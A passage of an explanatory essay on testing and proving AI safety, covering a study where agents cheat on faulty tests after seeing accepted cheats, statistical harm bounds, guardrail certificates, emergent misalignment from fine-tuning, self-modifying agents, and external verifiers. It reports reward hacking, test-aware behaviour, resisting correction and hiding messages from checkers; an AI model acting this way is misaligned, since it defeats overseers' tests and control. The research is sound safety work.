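All of these tests deal with one model at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. The study ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, and Vaid registered the predictions in advance.

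When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All of these agents had the same weights and the same rule in their instructions.

An accepted cheat is some evidence that nobody takes the rule seriously, which is a possible defense of the agents that copied it. A single sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw neither that sentence nor any earlier work. But 68% of agents still copied the cheat when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who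 then saw those cheats cheated anyway.

The effect has limits. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents who had started with an empty record. Fresh agents who took over with only the first agent's notes cheated in 39% of cases. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results concern obedience to a rule rather than moral judgement in general.

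They are still a clear counterexample to any claim that good conduct in isolation carries over to a group. But models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. A record like this raises the question of how much a tester can conclude from finding no failures.

### What a clean record shows

*ERTS* (Chaudhari, 2026) describes the Ethical Robustness Testing System, which scores the options in a dilemma from 0 to 1 on qualities such as harm to others, fairness and deception. It then alters some of the scores, by at most 0.5 each, and checks whether the model still chooses the same option. Chaudhari ran 250 such tests on each of six systems, two of them language models. Llama-3.2-1B failed 55 and Gemini 2.0 Flash failed none, so the testing system cleared Gemini for use in healthcare and hiring.

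Chaudhari cautions that Gemini may have reasoned from the description of the dilemma and ignored the numbers. If so, it passed for much the same reason that a chatbot that refuses everything is stable. It also isn't clear that a good judge should pass, because it may be right to change one's mind when an option's harm score rises from 0.3 to 0.8.

Even if every test is a fair one, a clean record leaves room for failures. Suppose a tester draws n answers independently and finds none harmful. If the true rate of harm is q, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − q)^n. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published a method in 1934 that turns this into an upper limit u on the rate. For a confidence of 1 − α, the limit is the rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only α/2:

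(1 − u)^n = α/2, so u = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

With 10,000 clean answers and 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and

u = 1 − 0.005^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.00053, or 0.053%.

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers in a test and none are harmful. If its true rate of harmful answers were above 0.053%, fewer than one such test in 200 would have no harmful answers. At a rate of 0.053%, a billion uses would produce about 530,000 harmful answers. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but a test of 10,000 answers is too small to establish that. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about 5.3 billion answers with none harmful.

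The formula uses α/2 because the full method also gives a lower limit and splits the permitted error between the two. A tester who wants only an upper limit can use all of α, which lowers the figure to 0.046%. One harmful answer among the 10,000 would raise the two-sided limit to about 0.074%. The 99% means that if many testers used this method, at least 99% of them would get limits that contain the true rate.

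The same formula gives an upper limit of 2.1% on Gemini's failure rate in Chaudhari's tests, if the 250 tests are independent. They may not be, because they consist of five alterations to each of 50 dilemmas. If all five alterations to a dilemma always pass or fail together, there are effectively only 50 trials, and the limit rises to 10%. For Claude Opus 5.5's 84 honest runs, the limit would be 6.1%, again assuming independence.

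These limits also apply only to an average. A rate of 0.05% could mean that everyone faces the same small risk, or that one user in 2,000 gets a harmful answer every time. A bound on the average doesn't rule out the second possibility, as a proof about all users would.

### Searching the tree of possible answers

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a language model by fixing a single prompt and sampling the model's answers to it. The bounds therefore don't cover other wordings of the same request. A judge, which may be a person, another model or a list of forbidden words, classifies each answer as harmful or not.

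If harmful answers are rare, a random sample will usually contain none, and the resulting lower bound on their rate will be zero. Nazeri and colleagues get a better lower bound by searching for harmful answers directly. They treat the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens along the path.

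Suppose a model starts its answer with "Sure" 10% of the time, and after "Sure" it continues with a forbidden instruction 2% of the time. This path has a probability of 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. An answer that contains the forbidden instruction counts as harmful however it continues, so the program can stop exploring this path and add 0.002 to its total. If it finds a second harmful path with a probability of 0.0005, the total rises to 0.0025. The paths don't overlap and no probability is negative, so the true probability of harm is at least 0.0025, whatever the unexplored paths contain.

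The program guides its search by comparing the model's activations with those typical of harmful answers. If this comparison is a poor guide, the program finds less and the lower bound stays small, but the bound is always valid.

The search can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because even if it finds no harmful answers, the unexplored branches could all be harmful. To set an upper limit on harm, the program would have to find complete harmless answers and add up their probabilities, as BEAVER does for acceptable ones. Matching the limit of 0.053% would require harmless answers with a combined probability of 99.947%, which is infeasible when a model can phrase a long answer in countless ways.

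In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B how to make an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so the Clopper-Pearson limits at 95% confidence were zero and 4.9%. The tree search proved a lower limit of about 6 in ten million. The true rate could lie anywhere between that lower limit and 4.9%, and these differ by a factor of about 80,000. The search also finds harmful answers, which developers can use to retrain the model. In another model, it found an odd opening token that sampling would almost never pick and that led to harmful text.

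These experiments used a crude judge that flagged any answer containing one of three chemical names, including acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. The lower bound therefore proves only that the model sometimes writes one of these names, not that its answers would help anyone build a bomb.

### A certified limit on risk

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies a model together with a guardrail that intervenes while the model writes. After each claim, usually a sentence, a second model estimates how likely the text so far is to be safe. If the estimate is too low, the program deletes the claim and has the model try again. The paper defines the risk of an answer as 1 minus the guardrail's final estimate.

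Kang and colleagues measure the average risk on a set of sample prompts and calculate an upper limit for the average over all prompts of the same kind. For example, if the average risk on 500 prompts is 5%, their formula gives a limit of about 7.5% at 95% confidence. The calculation needs no access to the model's weights, so a customer could do it for a commercial model. Kang and colleagues also show how to select settings that keep the risk below a chosen level.

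They tested this on two Llama models, using harmful requests with added strings of characters designed to defeat the models' safety training. When the permitted risk was 10%, the measured risk stayed below that limit for every setting they certified. The guardrail lowered the risk more than five other methods did, and it was much faster than generating ten answers and keeping the safest. These results are useful, but a risk of 10% is high. If the guardrail's estimates are accurate, that limit allows 100 million unsafe answers in a billion such requests.

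The certificate also depends on the guardrail's accuracy, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. By default, the same guardrail steers the writing and scores the result. If it misclassifies a certain kind of manipulation as friendly advice, it will let the manipulation through and score it as safe, so the certified risk will stay low. An independent judge would help, but it would also make errors. The earlier "probabilistic coverage" figures for guardrail classifiers had a similar weakness because they described a fitted distribution rather than real messages.

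A separate theorem states that the method changes the model's answers only by removing the unsafe ones. The theorem assumes that an answer is unsafe whenever its beginning is unsafe. In the reply "You should lie to her. That is what a coward would tell you," the first sentence looks like bad advice, but the reply as a whole isn't. A guardrail that checks one claim at a time may delete the whole reply.

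Kang and colleagues suggest replacing the safety score with a score for ethics or bias. The mathematics would work for any score between 0 and 1. The result would then limit how often a particular classifier rates the model's output as unethical, so someone would first have to show that those ratings track what is actually wrong.

### From the test to the world

A statistical bound may fail if the model's real uses differ from the tests, however large the sample. Suppose 10,000 tests of lone agents find no cheating, which puts the upper limit on the cheating rate at 0.053%. If agents in one of every hundred real tasks see a teammate's cheat that was accepted, and 94% of those agents cheat, the overall rate is at least 0.94%, nearly 18 times the limit.

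Tests of a single reply have the same problem. In an experiment reported in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, a language model played the user and continued conversations that had begun with an acceptable reply. In 45.9% of them, the model being tested broke the relevant requirement within the next three exchanges. A bound based on first replies would have missed all of these violations. The opening questions were meant to provoke violations, so 45.9% isn't the rate in ordinary use.

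The bound also assumes that nobody is looking for failures. If a prompt has a 0.053% chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who sends it 1,000 times has about a 41% chance of getting one. A determined attacker will do better by changing the prompt, as with the privacy chatbot that fails only under strong pressure. Testers can include known attacks in their samples, as Kang and colleagues did. But they designed those attacks against the underlying models, and an attacker who studies the guardrail as well could find prompts unlike any in the sample.

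Test results can also fail to predict a model's behavior in use if the model detects tests and behaves better during them. More testing then only gives a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests. Santos-Grueiro trained a small model to behave this way. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 described earlier suggested that commercial models may detect tests too.

A model that shows signs of knowing it is being tested may behave differently when it believes it isn't, so a tester has to check whether it does. One remedy is to sample real conversations from deployment. The resulting bound then covers only people who have already used the system, though, and calculating it still requires a judge that can recognize harm that the user didn't notice.

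## Whether a guarantee survives further training and self-modification

A bound based on real conversations applies only to the model that took part in them, and a proof covers only the weights that the verifier analysed. Developers often change those weights by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, to add a skill or correct a fault. The proof still holds for the old weights, but it applies to the new ones only if it allowed for the change.

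### How far the weights can move

Suppose a linear classifier approves a request x when the score w·x is positive and refuses it when the score is negative, where w is a list of weights. Every x in X has length at most 10, and a verifier has proved a margin of 0.2, meaning that every score on X is at least 0.2 away from zero. Further training then adds a vector d to the weights. If d is shorter than 0.02, each score changes by

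|d·x| ≤ |d|·|x| < 0.02 × 10 = 0.2.

No score can reach zero, so every verdict on X stays the same. If X contains an input of length 10 with a score of exactly 0.2, the limit cannot be higher, because an update of length 0.02 pointing directly away from that input would bring its score to zero.

The 0.02 limit applies to the total change in the weights across all later training, so twenty updates of length 0.001 could reach it if they all pointed in the same direction. The developer would then have to run the verifier again, which is easy for an aircraft controller that takes two minutes to check.

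A verifier can also treat a weight as one more quantity that varies. The proof about the privacy chatbot covered pressures from 0 to 2. If training replaces the 2 in its formula with some other number c, the network becomes

f(x) = 1 + ReLU(x) − c·ReLU(x − 1).

The output at a pressure of 2 is 3 − c, and across the whole range it is at least the smaller of 3 − c and 1. The address therefore stays private for every c up to 3. This proves stability under retraining when U(θ), the set of weights that training could produce, consists of all values of c up to 3. Such proofs are harder to find for large networks because the verifier has to bound products of uncertain weights and uncertain activations.

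Depth makes the permitted change much smaller. In the earlier example of 32 layers that each multiply differences by up to 10, a change in the first layer's weights passes through 31 more layers. With the same margin and input length as the linear classifier, the simple bound guarantees the verdicts only if that change is smaller than 2 × 10^−33, though the true limit may be far larger.

Fine-tuning moves the weights a long way by this standard. If it changes each of 8 billion weights by 0.00001, the weight vector moves by about 0.9, which is 45 times the limit for the linear classifier. Verifiers can prove little about a large language model's verdicts even when its weights are fixed, so proving something about every model that fine-tuning might produce is harder still.

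### Reusing a certificate after a change

Engineers can sometimes keep part of a guarantee when a system changes. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) describes a robot that moves between rooms in a warehouse with slippery floors. A certificate guarantees a probability of at least 0.88 that the robot will get from one room to the next without hitting a wall. Then somebody spills water in a third room, and nobody knows how the robot will move there.

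The certificate is a function C, related to the Lyapunov function. C is never negative, is at most 1 wherever the robot may start, and is at least 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3, in every unsafe state. Wherever C is below that level, it falls on average at every step until the robot reaches its target. A nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 or less and falls on average has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k, so the robot's chance of hitting a wall is at most 0.12.

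After the spill, Lutz and colleagues look up the lowest value m that C takes in the affected room. If m is at least 1, the new guarantee is

min(0.88, 1 − 1/m).

In their example this gives 0.70, which corresponds to an m of about 3.3. The robot has at most a 30% chance of reaching a state where C is that high. That limit covers both entering the wet room and hitting a wall, so the guarantee holds even if the robot stops on the wet floor. Lutz and colleagues prove that no higher figure is valid for every possible effect of the spill, given the same controller and certificate. In their experiments, the method took about a thousandth of the computation needed to certify the system again.

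The method requires the change to stay within a known region and the controller to stay the same. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model changes the controller itself, and one altered weight can affect the reply to almost any text. To use a similar argument, a developer would have to confine the update, for example by putting it in a separate module that an ordinary program switches on only for conversations about tax. The old guarantee would still hold for other conversations if the program never switched the module on for them.

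### Small updates with broad effects

Experiments suggest that fine-tuning often changes a model's behavior outside the task it was trained on. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was equally flawed in both cases, so knowing which skill was being taught was not enough to predict how the model's behavior would change.

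Later work makes it hard to rely on screening the training data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that harmful data with little effect on its own can have a hidden effect once clean data is added. A developer therefore can't certify two batches of data separately and conclude that training on both is safe. Both studies used small models, but they are counterexamples to any general rule that training on screened data preserves a model's values.

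*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that improve themselves, cites evidence that even fine-tuning on benign data can weaken a model's safety. Developers also use fine-tuning to make models safer, but they still have to test or verify the new model, because the small size of an update is no evidence that the model still behaves as it did before.

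### An agent that has to trust its successor

A system that writes its own successor determines what changes, so a lasting guarantee must carry over from each version to the next.

Theorists have mostly studied this with an idealized agent that acts only when it can prove, in some formal theory T, that the action is safe. Suppose the agent wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. It can't work out everything the successor will do, since it would then be as capable as the successor already. MIRI's *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the Vingean principle, and summarizes a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how such agents might reason. The agent has to argue in general terms:

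1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. The successor will therefore take only safe actions.

The agent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. It already assumes the second when it relies on T for its own decisions, but here it has to prove that step inside T. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that if T could prove the second step, T would also prove false statements. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem for self-modifying AI in 2013.

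Let A be the statement "this action is safe", for any action at all. Suppose T can prove "if T proves A, then A". Löb's argument runs as follows:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent, within T, to "if T proves L, then A".
2. If T proves L, it also proves that it proves L. Combining the two gives a proof of A. T is strong enough to carry out this reasoning about itself.
3. By assumption, A is true if T proves it. T has therefore proved "if T proves L, then A", which is equivalent to L.
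4. So T proves L. It can confirm that it has done so, and it concludes A.

The argument uses no facts about the action. If T could prove the second step of the agent's reasoning for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, and an agent that relied on it would approve anything, including leaking the address. With a sound theory, the agent cannot use this argument to approve a successor, even one identical to itself. Rice's theorem concerns a method that must judge every program, whereas this obstacle can stop an agent from approving one particular successor that is in fact safe.

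Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, use an informal example called the procrastination paradox to show why too much trust in an agent's later versions is dangerous. An agent wants somebody to press a button eventually and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Since the button gets pressed either way, it decides to wait. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent using standard set theory can't complete this argument, so it presses the button.

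### Ways round the obstacle and what they cost

The simplest way around the problem is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be standard set theory, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom that everything Tₙ proves is true. An agent using T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and cannot approve another successor this way. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ only raises the limit to 1,000 rewrites.

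Fallenstein and Soares consider another approach more promising. It uses an infinite sequence of theories, each of which can show that the next is right about a restricted kind of statement. These are statements that some property holds at every time, where a program can check the property for any given time. One such property is "up to time t, the chatbot has not revealed the address". An agent can then approve rewrites indefinitely. The restriction suits prohibitions better than duties, because "the chatbot will eventually warn the customer" does not have this form. It also excludes any ethical requirement that nobody can write a program to check.

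Stronger axioms also help. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a working version of "if provable, then true" in HOL4, a proof assistant. Their method assumes a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that standard set theory can't prove it exists. Most mathematicians would probably accept this assumption, but the agent's guarantee then depends on it. *Vingean Reflection*, an essay on open problems, notes that two constructions avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, although researchers remain dissatisfied with them. So Löb's theorem rules out the most obvious argument for stable self-modification without making it impossible.

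Other proposals restrict the successor or change the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent prove theorems but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean limiting the code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same problem in standard logics of knowledge and belief and offers two replacements that block Löb's argument. The first approach gives up some of the freedom to improve, and the second gives up some familiar rules of reasoning.

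Löb's theorem is about proofs, but using probabilities instead does not automatically avoid the problem. Fallenstein and Soares point out that one earlier probabilistic system had the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents that maximize expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own goals. In the simplest result, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once, and its success depends only on its outward behaviour. Modifying itself then cannot improve on the best plan, because an unmodified agent could behave in the same way. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since one decision settles everything and no version of the agent has to trust another. A second result lets the agent decide case by case, but assumes that its separate decisions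 are already well coordinated. Demski and colleagues say that such theorems are a long way from giving practical advice.

Keeping the checker outside the system would be more practical for a company. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every change a program makes to itself should come with a proof. Suppose a fixed checker accepts a new version only with a direct proof that the version keeps the address private and cannot alter or bypass the checker. If the checker is sound, every accepted version keeps the address private. People can make this argument from outside the system, so the system never has to prove its own theory sound. The drawback is that the system can never improve the checker or make a useful change if nobody finds a proof for it.

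All of this concerns agents that act on formal proofs, which language models don't do. In its summary, MIRI concedes that real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on proofs, but defends the model as the best one available for abstract reasoning about a successor. Because ethical properties are difficult to prove, Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, instead proposes estimating the probability of failure and making it as small as possible. Such an estimate may be as much as anyone can get for a learned system.

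### Agents that keep their goals

An agent might also leave its values alone because changing them would defeat its present goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove a version of this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They compare three kinds of agent, each able to rewrite itself at any time.

Suppose a chess program can replace its goal of winning with one that gives every outcome the top score of 1. It expects to win 60% of its games with its present goal, but would win 5% after the change. If the program judges the future by whatever goal it will have then, it expects a score of 1 and makes the change. If it ignores how the change would affect its later moves, it is indifferent and might make the change by accident. If it predicts how it would play afterward and judges the result by its present goal, it compares 0.60 with 0.05 and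 keeps that goal.

They prove that if the third kind of agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good, judged by the original goal. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster. The proof is by induction. A policy that would act worse in some situation the agent might meet has a lower expected value, so an optimal agent never selects it.

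The theorem assumes that the agent chooses optimally, knows what each modification would do, and has a fixed utility function that correctly represents its goal. It also assumes that nobody else modifies the agent and that the agent's beliefs about the world don't depend on how it has modified itself. A trained language model has no such utility function written in its weights, and its choices are not optimal. If it overestimates the value of some changes by 0.01, it may accept changes that each make it 0.01 worse by the original goal, and fifty of them could make it 0.5 worse. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its evidence, for example by altering the chessboard program to report a win.

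Everitt and colleagues also note that an agent with a badly specified goal will resist its designers' attempts to correct it, and that an agent meant to learn its values gradually may rewrite itself to stop learning. A developer who wanted a stable agent that could still be corrected would have to make accepting correction one of the things that stay fixed.

### Language models that revise themselves

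Recent experiments test existing systems, although most let the model change its instructions or its work rather than its weights. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. Stroganov ran this 54 times, sometimes setting no goal, sometimes asking the model to make itself happier, and sometimes asking it to make itself better.

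The two Claude models declared themselves finished in every run. GPT-4o did so in 11% of its runs, and Stroganov extended one of its other runs to 101 rounds. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred as stated values in the prompts of all six models and persisted through the longest run, although their wording changed. Stroganov acknowledges that the study measures the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. A prompt could change from "be honest" to "be honest unless it would upset the user" and still count as mentioning honesty, though the second version permits lying.

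In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) tested how value statements affect what agents produce. They put short statements in the instructions of agents that repeatedly improved a program. One statement favoured bold changes and another favoured caution. Across six tasks, with ten runs of 15 rounds for each statement, the bold agents outscored the cautious ones in roughly 79% of comparisons, and their programs differed in size and approach. In the main experiments, the researchers restored the original statement before every round so that agents could not revise it. When agents could revise the statements, the differences in performance narrowed. These values concern ways of working rather than ethics, but the result suggests that a statement of values can affect conduct and that self-revision can weaken its effect.

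Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to detect drift as it happens. They ran Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, through up to 20 improvement cycles on each of 189 tasks. A "Goal Drift Index" combined changes in the output's meaning, vocabulary, format and statistical pattern, and the program stopped if the index passed 0.44.

| Tasks | Gain in quality | Average drift index | Violations of constraints |
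|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |

All 170 violations occurred in the truthfulness tasks, although the drift index barely differs between those tasks and the others. Of the violations, 91 were fabrications and 48 were cases of overconfidence. An ordinary program can check the constraints on code, such as valid syntax.

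The index could still be useful as an alarm, but it doesn't provide a lasting guarantee. Sahoo and colleagues set the threshold using only 18 tasks, with three cycles each. They describe their limits on the risk of losing earlier gains as formal guarantees, but they calculate that risk from past stability, so a new kind of change could invalidate the calculation. The paper also reports conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled within 20 cycles, 27.5% and 91.5%, so it gives no reliable evidence that the process converges.

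A flaw can also persist through self-modification because each version inherits it. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of making improvements. Some of the practice tasks rewarded skipping the check that confirms a website's identity, and the first agent added a standing instruction to skip it. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks. Further rounds of score-guided improvement on clean tasks did not remove the flaw.

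## Proving the system around the model instead

A program outside the Hyperagents system could have rejected any code that skipped the identity check, whatever instructions the agents had inherited. A developer can take the same approach with any model, without proving anything about its reasoning. The developer assumes the model may produce any output and proves something about the ordinary program that decides which outputs take effect.

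### A check between the model and the world

Dalrymple and colleagues call this family of designs Guaranteed Safe AI. A world model predicts what an output would do, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the output against both. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI was built, so it can hold even if nobody understands the network.

Suppose a network controls a pump that gives a hospital patient a painkiller. Let x be the level of the drug in the patient's blood. Over an hour the body clears some of the drug, and the pump may then give a dose that raises the level by d, so

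next level = kx + d.

In the world model, k is between 0.7 and 0.9, because patients clear the drug at different speeds. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10. Before each dose, the verifier calculates the highest possible next level, 0.9x + d, and the pump gives the dose only if this is at most 10. Otherwise it gives nothing that hour.

At a level of 6, the network might output a dose of 4.5. The worst case is 5.4 + 4.5 = 9.9, so the pump gives the dose. If the network outputs 5, the worst case is 10.4 and the pump withholds the dose. A level that starts at or below 10 stays there indefinitely, because it is at most 10 after an approved dose and at most 9 after a withheld one. This proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it would still hold if the network were retrained, attacked, or replaced with a random number generator.

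But the specification covers only overdoses. If the network requests too much every hour, the patient gets nothing and stays in pain. The usual remedy is a simple backup controller. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example, a self-driving car must follow a full set of rules in the situations its designers modelled. Monitors check whether the designers' assumptions still hold, and if they don't, a backup system takes over and keeps the car within a smaller set of safety rules.

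Dalrymple and colleagues also grade each part by how much safety it would provide. World models range from none, through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to a model that experts have fully audited or even proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the impressions of human judges to a complete account of everything people might want in any situation. The pump needs only a single limit and an equation that a doctor could audit. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs far more, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network.

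### Ethical rules that a tool can check exhaustively

Rule-based ethical agents compare actions with ranked moral rules instead of a single limit. Such an agent has a list of plans, beliefs about which rules each plan would break, and a short program that picks the plan with the least serious violations. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues have verified such agents, including the robot described earlier that follows Asimov's laws, by model checking, which examines every state a program can reach.

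Suppose a rescue robot has three possible plans and two rules. The more important rule forbids endangering a person, and the other forbids damaging property. The robot may believe that a plan breaks neither rule, only the first, only the second, or both, which makes four possibilities for each plan and 64 combinations for all three. A model checker can run the program that selects a plan on all 64 and confirm that the robot never picks a plan it believes would endanger somebody when it believes another would not. Real agents have more beliefs, and these change over time, but the selection program is still small enough for a tool to analyse.

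This comes close to a proof of stable ethical reasoning. The same beliefs always lead to the same choice, the ranking doesn't drift, and anyone can read the rules and object to them. But Dennis, Fisher and colleagues proved that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available *to the best of its beliefs*. In a robot, those beliefs often come from a neural network that turns camera images into statements such as "there is a person ahead". If that network misses one person in a thousand, the robot may drive at that person while following its rules. Drechsler and Plump's reasoning program had the same weakness because it relied on marks such as "violates autonomy".

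A language model could replace the camera network by reading a user's story and deciding which rules each option would break, but this would bring back the wording problem. In the study of Reddit dilemmas, retelling a story from another point of view changed about a quarter of the verdicts. If retelling also changes the language model's answers about the rules, the agent's choices will be unstable even though its rules stay the same.

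### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software-testing library Hypothesis, extends this complaint to the whole approach in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it as part of a portfolio of methods, but argues that a proof relative to a world model doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time listing the threats directly and asking why each one would or wouldn't be a problem.

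This objection is partly right, as the pump shows. A patient with failing kidneys might keep 98% of the drug each hour. If the level were 6, the approved dose of 4.5 would then raise it to 10.38. The proof is still correct, but it covers only patients who clear at least 10% of the drug in an hour.

Supporters reply that a world model can be inexact as long as the truth is among the possibilities it allows. If k can be anything up to 1, the model covers every patient, because the body doesn't make the drug. The verifier would then approve a dose of at most 4 at a level of 6. The hospital no longer needs to know anything about the patient's kidneys, but patients with healthy kidneys sometimes get less pain relief than they safely could.

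This reply works well for pumps but much less well for conversation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way, as a set of possible behaviours, with the verifier checking every one. For a chatbot, any set wide enough to be certain of covering the real user would include someone who would misuse almost any sentence, so the verifier could approve only silence. Narrowing the set would require claims about psychology that nobody can prove. Some of the approach's leading supporters accept that it doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and recommend it for power grids and supply chains instead.

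Critics also doubt that the approach will extend to physical machines as far as its supporters hope. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to check its onboard software for internal faults, but nobody had a proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop its computer.

The sharpest exchange concerns machines that synthesize DNA. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro proposed requiring such machines to prove that their products are safe. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't even know what all the DNA in the human body does. Omohundro has replied that the machine would only need to check whether a sequence is on a list that a safety board has approved. This makes the proof easy, because comparing two sequences is ordinary programming,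 but it leaves the hard judgement to the board, which is roughly what Hatfield-Dodds said would happen. Still, approving sequences one at a time requires much less scientific knowledge than a complete theory of human biology would.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a sufficiently capable AI will find whatever weaknesses a system has, so a system without a proof of safety probably isn't safe from it. They want the AI to submit a proof with each piece of work for a small trusted program to check. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. A devious AI might still hide a message in its choice among several correct answers. Some supporters would therefore also require a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can choose only whether to answer.

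Hatfield-Dodds raises two doubts about relying on such restricted tools. First, hand-written or generated software may not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so companies will want to use the learned systems anyway. Second, someone can turn a tool into an agent with a trivial loop that repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries out the answer. The second doubt applies only where nothing checks the actions. For example, a pump that blocks large doses will block them whether a tool or an agent requests them.

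Another objection, now weaker, is that a proof about a chatbot is little use to somebody who talks to it over the internet and cannot tell whether the proved system wrote the reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model in advance and then prove cryptographically that this model produced each response. If somebody had a theorem about the model's weights, such a proof could connect it to the replies that users receive. But it gives no evidence that those weights behave well, since a provider could commit to a harmful model just as easily.

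### What cheap proof has changed

Even the critics expected AI to help find proofs, and it has helped a great deal. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote it largely on its own in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November and runs to 17.4 million lines. Six checkers have confirmed it, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

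Smaller projects no longer need a laboratory's budget. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes using a summer vacation to have Claude formalize a recent result in financial mathematics. The proof was finished three weeks later and ran to more than 100,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. Traytel used a subscription rather than special access, knew little about the field, and mostly encouraged Claude to keep going.

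The project most relevant to AI safety concerns ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which describes a collaboration with the company Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Developers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to look for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the researchers automatically converted the fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail.

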